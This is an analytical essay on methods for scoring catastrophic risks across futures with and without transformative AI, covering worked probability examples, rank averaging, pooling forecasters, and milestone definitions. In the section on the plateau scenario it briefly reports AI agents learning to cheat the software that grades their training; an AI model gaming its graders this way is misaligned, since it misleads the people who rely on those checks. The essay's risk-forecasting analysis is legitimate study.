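Suppose TAI has a 40% chance of arriving at the start of 2035, a 40% chance of arriving at the start of 2055, and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2100. Risks are counted from the start of 2027. The risk of a pandemic catastrophe is 0.1% a year until TAI arrives, then zero, because TAI brings effective defences. The transition to TAI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. To keep the comparison simple, both catastrophes are equally severe.

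| Branch | Chance | Years without TAI | Pandemic risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI in 2035 | 40% | 8 | 0.8% | 10% |
| TAI in 2055 | 40% | 28 | 2.8% | 10% |
| No TAI before 2100 | 20% | 73 | 7.0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 29 | 2.8% | 8% |

The pandemic total is 0.4 × 0.80% + 0.4 × 2.76% + 0.2 × 7.04%, or 2.83%. The no-TAI branch has a probability of only 0.2, but it contributes 1.41 percentage points, half of the total, because it covers the most years. It accounts for 14.6 (0.2 × 73) of the 29 years that people spend without TAI on average.

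The four treatments report this situation as follows:

| Treatment | Pandemic | Transition | Transition ÷ pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the branch | 1.8% | 10% | 5.6 |
| Count it as zero | 1.4% | 8% | 5.6 |
| Side by side | 1.8% if TAI comes; 80% chance that it does | 10% if TAI comes; 80% chance that it does | 5.6 if TAI comes |
| Own column | 1.8% with TAI, 7.0% without; 2.8% overall | 10% with TAI, 0% without; 8% overall | 2.8 |

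Dropping the branch makes the transition risk appear 5.6 times as large as the pandemic risk, instead of 2.8 times. Counting the branch as zero gives the same ratio, because it multiplies both conditional figures by 0.8. This second method accounts for the chance of no arrival and gives the correct transition risk, but it halves the pandemic risk.

The doubling hardly depends on the 0.1%. With McAleese's total of about 0.003% a year for state risks, the pandemic row would fall to roughly 0.09%, and dropping the branch would still double the ratio, from about 86 to about 174. Priorities would not change, since AI risk is far larger either way. Given the branch's 20% weight, dropping it could change priorities when the two risks are within a factor of about two of each other.

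### If the danger outlasts the transformation

The example's results depend heavily on the assumption that pandemic risk stops when TAI arrives. If the risk instead continues at 0.1% a year whether or not TAI arrives, people are exposed for 73 years in each of the three branches, and the total is 7.0% regardless of the chance of arrival. A scheme can then score pandemic risk without forecasting TAI. The transition risk is now only 1.1 times as large as the pandemic risk, and dropping the branch without TAI would raise that ratio to 1.4 by inflating only the transition figure.

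TAI might also make other dangers worse. The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes a possible future in which TAI has the right goals but advances other risky technologies, such as bioengineering, faster than anyone can manage them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the extinction hazard in a world run by TAI rises with consumption, so faster growth increases the danger.

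If the pandemic rate doubles to 0.2% a year after TAI, the risk before 2100 is 12.9% with arrival in 2035, 11.1% with arrival in 2055 and 7.0% with no arrival. The no-arrival branch, which held half of the pandemic risk in the original example, is now the safest of the three, and dropping it overstates the total (12.0% instead of 11.0%). So a rater needs to say for every state risk whether TAI ends it, leaves it unchanged or increases it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether leaving out the no-arrival branch makes the total too high or too low.

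### Why ranks cannot be averaged

The calculations above work because probabilities measure a quantity. Weighted averages of importance scores from 1 to 10, like those in the Longterm Wiki's grid, do not work in the same way. Two raters might agree on the order of four dangers, from smallest to largest: misaligned AI without TAI, pandemics with TAI, misaligned AI with TAI, and pandemics without TAI.

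| Danger | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, no TAI | 1 | 1 |
| Pandemics, TAI comes | 4 | 4 |
| Misaligned AI, TAI comes | 5 | 8 |
| Pandemics, no TAI | 9 | 9 |

With weights of 80% and 20%, pandemics average 5.0 for both raters, while misaligned AI averages 4.2 for rater A and 6.6 for rater B. The raters disagree about which risk matters more overall only because rater A gives the third danger on the list a 5 and rater B gives it an 8. Both scores are correct if they are only meant to rank the dangers.

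Scores can be averaged if each step on the scale stands for the same amount of something, such as one percentage point of risk or a fixed number of expected deaths. On many scales, each point means ten times as much risk, so the scores need to be converted to risks before averaging. Suppose 6 stands for a 10% risk and 2 for 0.001%, with weights of 80% and 20%. The weighted average score is 5.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.6%, but the weighted average of the risks themselves is 8%.

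Blank cells cause a less visible version of the problem. A rater who thinks the risk of misaligned AI doesn't apply without TAI may leave its no-TAI cell empty. Spreadsheet averaging functions normally skip empty cells, so that row's average leaves out the no-TAI branch while the other rows' averages include it. If the rater means zero risk, the cell needs a zero, which a scale starting at 1 doesn't allow.

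### When one catastrophe forestalls another

The example adds up each risk as if the other did not exist. But a pandemic that destroyed civilisation in 2040 would also prevent TAI from arriving in 2055, so nobody would face the transition risk. Allowing for this lowers the transition total from 8.0% to 7.9%. The correction is small because only 0.8% or 2.8% of the pandemic risk comes before TAI. It grows when events that would prevent TAI are likely to come first.

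An entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest, by a modeller with experience in health economics, tested how much such competition matters for estimates like Carlsmith's. The entry describes his chain as a one-person hurdle race in which humanity loses if AI clears every hurdle. The modeller added two other runners. One represented catastrophes unrelated to uncontrolled AI, including mass extinction from other causes, lasting totalitarian rule and the deliberate misuse of AI. The other represented a solution to AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) so complete that the risk of losing control fell to zero. Whichever runner finished first determined the outcome.

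The numbers came from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. To isolate the effect of the race, the modeller fixed the probability of each step at the survey's average, drew the dates at random from respondents' answers and simulated the race thousands of times. Multiplying the probabilities without dates gave a 9.8% risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. The race gave 6.7%, nearly a third less.

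In a model that draws individual dates instead of using the survey's medians, delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of losing control. The model counts cases in which alignment is solved before an AI catastrophe, and about a fifth of the respondents expected strictly that order. The median dates alone, 2054–2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, suggest that the solution comes slightly too late.

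The modeller did not present the difference as a net gain in safety, since quite a lot of the missing probability had moved to nuclear war, totalitarian rule and other bad outcomes. The entry also lists several weaknesses of the model:

- It treats alignment as a single event that removes the risk entirely, while real progress would probably come in steps.
- It makes progress depend on time, although money or expertise may be what holds it back.
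- Some survey questions were ambiguous, and none of them asked about catastrophe before 2070 specifically.
- Respondents who gave no date for solving alignment count as people who think it impossible, which is a guess about what they meant.

A reader of the entry objected to its use of "s-risk" for totalitarian rule that permanently limits human flourishing. Researchers who focus on suffering use the term for much worse outcomes, such as torture on a large scale. This dispute is about terminology and doesn't affect the 6.7% figure. Nate Soares had raised a deeper objection to any chain of this kind, which is that it treats catastrophe as requiring six things to go wrong, when one could equally assume catastrophe by default and list the things that have to go right. His objection also applies to the race, because the race keeps Carlsmith's hurdles.

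The model's most serious limitation for futures without TAI is that it forces AI to arrive before 2070 in every run. It also starts counting other extinction risks only when AI arrives. The model therefore cannot score a future without TAI, or even one in which a pandemic comes first. Its method would work for both if the modeller added a chance that AI never arrives and modelled AI's arrival and the other risks from the same starting year.

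### What a future without TAI contains

The no-TAI column needs a fuller description of its world than "the present, continued". The plateau scenario in *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), provides one based on four assumptions. AI companies run out of high-quality training data, so more computing power brings little improvement. Systems that act on their own keep losing track of long tasks, and often learn to cheat the software that grades their training. Businesses take years to build AI into complicated work. Geopolitical tension and disappointing returns make investors reluctant to pay for larger data centres.

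The scenario splits in 2027, when the leading company does one last, very large training run. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI stocks collapse, and people get used to cheap and useful tools. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations defend themselves, and nobody uses AI to create a new biological weapon. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds well enough to revive the industry. A rival releases a comparable system for anyone to download, and a research group removes its safeguards. Hackers use the uncensored versions against small companies and local governments, and the major powers respond with laws banning the open publication of large models.

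Both endings belong in a no-TAI column, but they need different scores. Cyberattacks are a manageable nuisance in one and a crisis that sets governments against each other in the other, so a single value would have to average the two. CFG thinks AI will probably disrupt society, because existing systems can already change how people work.

CFG's scenario ends in 2029, seven decades short of a column with a 2100 horizon. It also dates the plateau to late 2026, which already looks too early because METR's measurements this year exceeded the median expert's expectations. A plateau could still come later, at a higher level of capability, and leave more dangerous tools than those in the scenario.

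The risk in a future without TAI also depends on why TAI is absent. If a ban is well enforced, governments are cooperating and may manage other technologies well too. If a catastrophe prevented TAI, the no-TAI column has to include that catastrophe. The hypothetical rater who put 30% on no arrival attributed 4 of those 30 percentage points to catastrophes on the list, so the catastrophe risk in that rater's no-TAI column cannot be below 4/30, or about 13%. If the rater entered 7%, calculated from a constant yearly rate, it would contradict the earlier answer.

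Some people consider non-arrival worse than any of this suggests. Rethink Priorities quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because people kill themselves with synthetic biology, or else because stagnation and authoritarian rule wear societies down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes the standpoint of people already alive, who will all die without a radical advance in medicine. A scheme that counts those deaths has an enormous entry in its no-TAI column, while one that counts only catastrophes threatening humanity as a whole leaves them out. Whoever designs the scheme has to settle this before anyone fills in the column, because it affects the column more than any hazard rate discussed above.

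### Whether the danger lasts

Filling in the column also requires a view on whether today's level of risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between inventing powerful technology and learning to control it. If he was right, a future without TAI may be dangerous for a century or two and fairly safe afterwards. If the danger lasts, the cumulative risk keeps rising as the horizon lengthens. The chance of getting through ten centuries is about 11% at a risk of 20% per century, compared with 99% at 0.1% per century.

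Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that people who believe existential risk is very high today can justify spending heavily to reduce it only if it later falls very low, and that they have little reason to expect this. With 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life at today's value. (One sentence in the paper gives 160, but the paper's table lists that figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the benefit falls to 0.4 of a century.

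He then examines three proposed ways out of the time of perils:

- **Wisdom.** Humanity might become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would cut risk by the required factor. Even a perfect world government would give a country with 5% of the world's population at most twenty times as much reason to care about humanity's survival.
- **Wealth.** Richer societies might spend more on safety and bring risk down, as some of them have done with pollution. Aschenbrenner had built an economic model with this result. Thorstad objects that it makes consumption the source of danger, when the worst dangers come from new technology, and that safety technology can be risky itself: a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not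 done so far.
- **Settling space.** Other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts all natural risk at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, against 1 in 6 for existential risk overall, so this would remove almost none of the total.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, because the question is too large for a single paper. This makes his argument especially relevant to the no-TAI column, where that possibility is excluded by definition. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, expects the extinction rate to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because AI with the right goals would block other threats. Even if this optimism is justified for futures with TAI, a rater cannot apply all of it to futures without TAI. Rethink Priorities also doubts the argument that AI would end the time of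 perils. It lists 18 premises that a strong form of the argument may need and thinks a low credence in it is reasonable, though it does not assign a probability to each premise.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since given the wealth argument a better model. They start from a world that already contains risky technology, so halting development would not make it safe. Further development can lower risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety, and the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero. This answers the objection that safety depends on slowing technology down, but it remains as doubtful as before that governments would choose well. A no-TAI future could then become safer over time if other science keeps advancing, but if all research stagnates, it would stay exposed to whatever dangerous technology it already has.

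Readers of a shorter version of Thorstad's paper raised a different objection. They argued that humanity's long survival shows risk was low for most of its history, so anyone who thinks it is high now already accepts one large jump, and a return to a low level is not obviously stranger than staying at the new one. One added that people rarely face a one-in-four chance of death repeatedly, because either they die or the danger passes. Another replied that many simple patterns, such as a random walk or a slow oscillation, would keep the risk high for a long time after a jump, and the first conceded having overlooked oscillation. The exchange makes a permanent risk of 20% per century look less like the natural default, but it offers no mechanism that would lower the risk on any particular date.

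A rater who scores risks up to 2100 can leave the distant future open but still has to choose how the rate changes within this century. In the worked example, suppose that vaccines and monitoring improve without TAI, so that in 2060 the pandemic rate in the no-TAI branch falls to a tenth of its earlier level. The branch's risk drops from 7.0% to 3.6%, and the overall pandemic risk from 2.8% to 2.2%. The transition risk is then 3.7 times the pandemic risk, compared with 2.8 times in the full calculation and 5.6 times if the branch is left out.

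## Combining raters who expect very different dates

Raters can disagree about when TAI will arrive, about how dangerous its arrival would be, or about both. Suppose one rater, Dina, gives TAI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, while another, Emil, puts both figures at 30%. Both enter a score of 9%, so a reader who sees only the scores would think they agree. But if TAI became certain to arrive by then, Dina's score would rise to 10% and Emil's to 30%.

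Published estimates are hard to compare for similar reasons. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who keeps a database of such figures, warned that most come with different definitions and caveats. For example, Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Ord's covers a century. Ord also thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would arrive after that.

### Whether to average or multiply first

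Averaging the two scores gives 9%. Averaging the parts first gives a 60% chance of arrival and a 20% conditional risk, which multiply to 12%. The extra three points come from combinations that neither rater believes:

| | 10% risk if TAI arrives | 30% risk if TAI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of arrival | 9% (Dina) | 27% (nobody) |
| 30% chance of arrival | 3% (nobody) | 9% (Emil) |

The average of all four cells is 12%.

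Averaging the scores gives the probability of the catastrophe if you trust both raters equally and keep each rater's dates and conditional risks together. Averaging the parts makes sense if you think a person's dates have no bearing on their view of the danger. It is also the only option when one panel supplies the dates and another supplies the conditional risks, because no rater has given both.

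The general rule, which *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses to explain a related puzzle, is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is an average across raters and the covariance, cov, measures how far x and y rise and fall together. Here x is the chance of arrival and y is the conditional risk. The covariance is minus three percentage points, since the rater with the higher chance gives the lower risk. In a group where people who expect TAI also fear it more, the covariance would be positive, and averaging the parts first would make the total too low.

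The plain average of the two conditional risks is 20%, but an arrival would be evidence that Dina understood the matter better than Emil, which is a reason to give her estimate more weight. Weighting each conditional risk by that rater's chance of arrival gives (0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 15%. Multiplying this by the average chance of 60% gives the 9% total, so the published chance of arrival, conditional risk and total risk are consistent.

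### Asking by date range

One conditional risk per rater is not enough if the danger depends on when TAI comes, so in the procedure below raters give a separate conditional risk for each date range. Most of the procedure follows a 2022 exercise, with the no-TAI column proposed in the previous section added as a last row.

1. Divide the years up to the horizon into ranges and add a last row for no arrival before the horizon.
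2. Ask each rater for the chance that TAI arrives in each range. All the rows, including the last, must add up to 100%.
3. Ask for the risk of catastrophe if TAI arrives in that range. In the last row, ask for the risk if it does not arrive.
4. Multiply along each row, add the results, and show the rater how the sum compares with an overall estimate given beforehand.
5. Keep every rater's rows. For a group figure, average the chances in each row and weight the conditional risks by those chances, as with Dina and Emil.

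The 2022 exercise began on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers how the risk from AI varies with the date on which AGI arrives, since earlier surveys had apparently asked only about the overall risk or the dates. The forecaster who posts under that name started from an overall chance of about 50% that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and then broke it down:

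| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The sum matches the original guess, but the probabilities for the periods leave none for AGI never arriving. The last period is also open-ended. If any of its 38 percentage points represent futures in which AGI never arrives, the table assigns those futures a 45% risk of a catastrophe that could not happen without AGI.

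Suppose for illustration that 20 of the 38 points belong in a no-arrival row with zero AI risk. The last period then contributes 18% × 45%, or 8.1%, and the total falls from 50.45% to 41.45%. The risk given arrival rises slightly, to 51.8%, because the remaining arrivals come earlier on average and elifland considers early arrival more dangerous.

In October 2022 the thread became a forecasting question, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). It displays an existential risk of 50% for arrival before 2025 and for 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. The column heading describes these figures as the visitor's own prediction, but they are probably starting values taken from the crowd's forecast. They therefore deserve little weight as a consensus, though they are still useful for comparison. Combining elifland's dates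 with these risks gives a total of 22%, so the whole difference of 28 points comes from views about danger. Moving 20 points of probability to no arrival lowers this total by only 3 points, compared with 9 before. The size of the error from counting no-arrival futures as arrivals depends on the risk in the row where they were counted.

### Why the danger might depend on the date

Both sets of figures give lower risks for later dates, although elifland's fall only from 65% to 45%. Elifland explained this by dividing the half of futures that go well into three parts. In 10% of all futures, alignment is fairly easy, and the date makes little difference. In another 20%, researchers succeed through hard technical work, probably helped by weaker AI systems. Extra years would let more people join the field, but might leave less time to study strong systems. In the last 20%, governance also slows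 development. Elifland was unsure whether a later date helps in these futures. It would probably bring more warning shots (accidents that alarm people without destroying them), but the companies leading by then might care less about safety.

elifland also posted the thread on LessWrong, where a commenter reported giving higher risks for late arrival than they had expected to. This person thought AGI would come soon, so AGI in 2042 would need an explanation. Perhaps the forecasters who expected slower progress had been right all along. But perhaps there had been a frightening accident in 2025, then a ban lasting 15 years, which ended when North Korea built the technology. By that time AI would be cheaper to build and would probably improve faster once somebody started, which makes this kind of world more dangerous than one with slow, steady progress. The commenter was very unsure about the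 late risks in any case.

This is a problem for pooling because two raters can fill in the same cell while imagining different worlds. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s would read that row as ordinary progress, while the commenter would read it partly as the end of a ban. A scheme can ask each rater to write a sentence on what has happened before TAI in each row. Weighting each score by the probability the rater gives that row also helps, since it reduces the influence of people who find the row surprising.

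Other things will have changed by then too. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2035. The United States would probably still develop TAI, but China might be ahead if it learned to make its own chips. Other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leading developers, and AI at the current level would have had a decade to spread through the economy. The essay also argues that the value of a future without an AI takeover may depend on when TAI arrives. If it does, a scheme that scores severity as well as probability would need a separate severity score for each date range.

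### Three ways to pool the dates

A group forecast needs a rule for combining the raters' probabilities in each row. The simplest rule is to average them, and another is to take the median. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). They multiply the n raters' odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability.

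The choice matters most to a minority that puts much of its weight on no arrival. In this invented example, four raters agree and a fifth thinks TAI will probably not come this century:

| TAI arrives | Each of the four | The fifth | Average probability | Average odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 70% | 4% | 56.8% | 51.1% | 70% |
| 2050–2099 | 25% | 6% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 25% |
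| Not before 2100 | 5% | 90% | 22.0% | 12.8% | 5% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.2% | 100% |

The fifth rater's 90% has no effect on the median, and neither would 100%. Averaging probabilities gives each rater a weight of one fifth. Averaging odds gives a result between the two here, but it is very sensitive to any rater who is nearly certain. If one of the other four lowers the no-arrival chance from 5% to 0.01%, the result from averaging odds drops from 12.8% to 4.0%, while the average probability drops only from 22% to 21%. If that rater enters 0%, averaging odds gives 0% whatever the others think. A table with no row for no arrival, like elifland's, would have the same effect if someone copied it into the scheme and read the missing row as zero.

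This difference also affects the risk scores. In the previous section's pandemic example, the risk was 1.8% with TAI and 7.0% without it. If those two numbers stay fixed, the overall pandemic risk is 2.1% with the median, 2.5% with averaged odds and 2.9% with averaged probabilities.

The probabilities obtained by averaging odds also fail to add up to 100%, and this is the main objection to the method in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. The essay argues for averaging probabilities instead, especially when one expert is roughly right and nobody knows which. A commenter replied that the rows can be rescaled afterwards, which in the example raises the no-arrival chance from 12.8% to 15.4%. The essay's author answered that the pooled chance then depends on which other questions the organisers asked. A group asked only whether TAI will arrive gets 12.8%, but the same group with the same beliefs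 gets 15.4% if it also has to give dates.

The case for averaging odds is that extreme forecasts can contain real information. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who watch the same evidence but stop at different times. The better-informed forecasters tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging the odds worked better than averaging the probabilities. Averaging odds also did best on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with a mean squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for medians and 0.122 for averaged probabilities. These figures give more weight to recent forecasts, which helped more than changing the rule did. Without that weighting, all three errors were between 0.130 and 0.138.

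These tests are weak evidence about a question that nobody can check until 2100 and on which none of the raters has a track record. For a table of dates, averaging probabilities is the better default. The rows still add up to 100%, a minority view keeps its proportional weight, and the group total equals the average of the individual scores. But averaging doesn't suit every group. If two experts both start at 50% and each falls to 25% after seeing independent evidence, the combined evidence justifies 10%, which is lower than any of the three rules would give.

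### Keeping the disagreement visible

A pooled number can come with a measure of how much the raters disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model that gives both for Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers for their own probabilities, and the median of their overall probabilities is 9.15%. A few researchers have no overall probability because they were reluctant to accept the breakdown into six steps. Users can weight the researchers' estimates as they like and add their own.

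The model fits a curve to the spread of the reviewers' answers for each of the six premises, then multiplies the curves together. In one version, about 10% of experts would put the total risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. The result is a distribution of expert opinions, and a wide one means that the pooled figure depends on whom the organisers invited.

The model also shows why the mean, rather than the median, is the figure to report for the probability of a catastrophe. Its builders started from Carlsmith's 5% and added more and more uncertainty to each of the six probabilities. The median overall probability fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces many very small results, which pull the median down, and a few large ones, which keep the mean up. If catastrophe is the default, as in Soares' objection to such chains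 of probabilities, the effect reverses and the median rises with uncertainty.

The model treats each reviewer's six answers as independent, so it can combine one person's answer on feasibility with another's on takeover. This is a weakness because a reviewer who gives a high answer to one question may well give high answers to the others. Losing those combinations may be why one of the model's fitted curves puts half of all experts below 1%, far under the 9.15% median of the reviewers' actual totals.

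### When to show groups separately

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, the year by which AGI is 50% likely, and where people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources. It defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

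The median risk was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The median year for AGI was 2033, and 73% of respondents named 2035 or earlier. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in this group's risk estimates. Because the dates were so close together, they could not have explained much of that variation.

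Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Opinion on takeover by misaligned AI differed by timeline. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer, so the average was close to zero (−0.14 on a scale from −2, much less, to +2, much more). When respondents could pick up to three areas for significant extra investment, advocacy, policy and governance ranked near the top, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

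Critics objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and that many attendees had read memos about power grabs before answering. The organisers accepted part of this but thought the memos had less influence than the critics suggested. The survey also lacks the data that would be most useful for a scoring scheme. Its risk question covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment and doesn't vary with the date of AGI, and no question covers the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive. Every respondent named a year by 2045, so each gives AGI at least even odds by then, but the probability they would give to no arrival before 2100 could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

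The result on misaligned AI suggests checking whether each group's numbers lead to the same decision before pooling them. Pooling does little harm if they do, but if the groups would fund opposite things, following their average means choosing something that few of them support. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river restoration, similarly argues that large differences between experts may reflect schools of thought, and that it can be better to work out what each school's view implies than to combine them. Two clusters of forecasts, like those Adamczewski found near 0% and 100% for full automation by 2100, are another sign that a pooled figure will represent almost nobody's view. The organisers should decide how to form the groups, for instance by median arrival date, before they see the risk scores. Otherwise they can draw the boundary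 wherever it makes the contrast look largest.

Dates may be the wrong way to divide raters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Averaging those probabilities gives 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither group moved much towards the other, so the choice between these methods, whose results differ sixfold, matters more than anything the participants learned from each other.

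Both groups expected AI that beats people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains to arrive by 2100, with a median chance of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. If risk is scored from that milestone, the groups disagree almost entirely about the risk once it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, so if risk were scored from this later change, the groups would disagree about its date by about four centuries.

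## When there are several transformations

A rater could reasonably date the arrival of TAI either from when AI outperforms people at almost all paid mental work or from when it becomes the main force in the world. A scheme with a single arrival date can use only one of these, so it has no separate stage for the years when AI does most of the work but people still make the decisions. If both milestones change the risks, both are transformation points, and the scheme needs to allow more than one.

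### How far apart the milestones are

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers contain the most striking gap. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted. The combined forecasts gave even odds of the first by 2047 and the second by 2116, 69 years later.

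AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Both dates moved earlier and the gap between them shrank to 56 years, according to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey round | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
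| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. They probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

Other forecasters expect much shorter gaps. In July 2026, the Metaculus community forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a little over four years later.

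The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a longer sequence. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Later milestones include an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work, and then superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder of January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead). All three dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who expects a ban or a pause should move them later.

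### Separating real gaps from wording

If respondents to AI Impacts' surveys took the definitions literally, the gap between their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation can't be a real interval between two events. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it.

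They do mention two differences between the questions. They told only the people who answered about tasks to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. This could be a bias or a correction, since people who answered about "every task" may not have thought of the hard cases.

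The gap between tasks and occupations is large whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities, so the question format does not explain it. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median wait for even odds was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, and the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The format did affect the answers for high-level machine intelligence, where asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the wait for even odds from 17 to 34 years.

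Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers into one forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. Combining them is still safer for a scoring scheme, because treating them separately would add a half-century stage that may be only an artifact of the questionnaire.

The Metaculus and AI Futures gaps are more likely to be real, because the later milestones are harder and their definitions don't require them to arrive together. People also seem to distinguish between AI that can make a major discovery and AI that can do most of their job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be capable of at least 80% of their own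 work by then. Among staff at the AI company Anthropic, the shares were 91% and a little over half. AI could plausibly meet the first standard well before the second.

One way to check for wording effects is to ask the same rater when machines will be able to do all tasks and when they will be able to do all occupations. A rater who answers 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations should be able to name a job that machines still can't do in 2080. If the rater can't, the gap is probably an artefact of the wording.

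The rater should also estimate the wait directly by asking, "If the earlier milestone arrives in 2030, how long until the later one?" Subtracting median dates doesn't answer this. Suppose the earlier milestone is certain to arrive in 2028, and the later one has a 55% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 45% chance of never arriving. The medians are four years apart, but there is a 45% chance that the wait never ends.

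### Whether there is a point at all

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone, and their essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a wider case for gradual change. They think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so faster progress in the laboratory need not mean faster effects on society. They also think deployment is slow wherever mistakes are costly. They collected about 50 systems that predict individuals' behaviour, for example to set bail or insurance terms, and found that most use decades-old statistical techniques. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than twenty years because nobody could put unsafe cars on the roads to gather data.

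The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. Its forecasters care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using their own products, so they could automate their research while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt AI. The project also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the long wait for these cars reflects how much data current systems need, and future systems may need less.

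Neither side expects a single moment of transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in its own development to grow gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". The AI Futures Project accepts this and says its model contains no discontinuities, only very fast growth. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

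So the disagreement is about steepness, which determines how much the exact position of a transformation point matters. Lifland and colleagues measure progress partly by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder arrives at an uplift of 20, which would be in May 2028. Setting the threshold at 32 instead, as the group's full model does in its median case, delays the date by about three and a half months. If the excess doubled only every five years, the same change would delay it by three and a half years.

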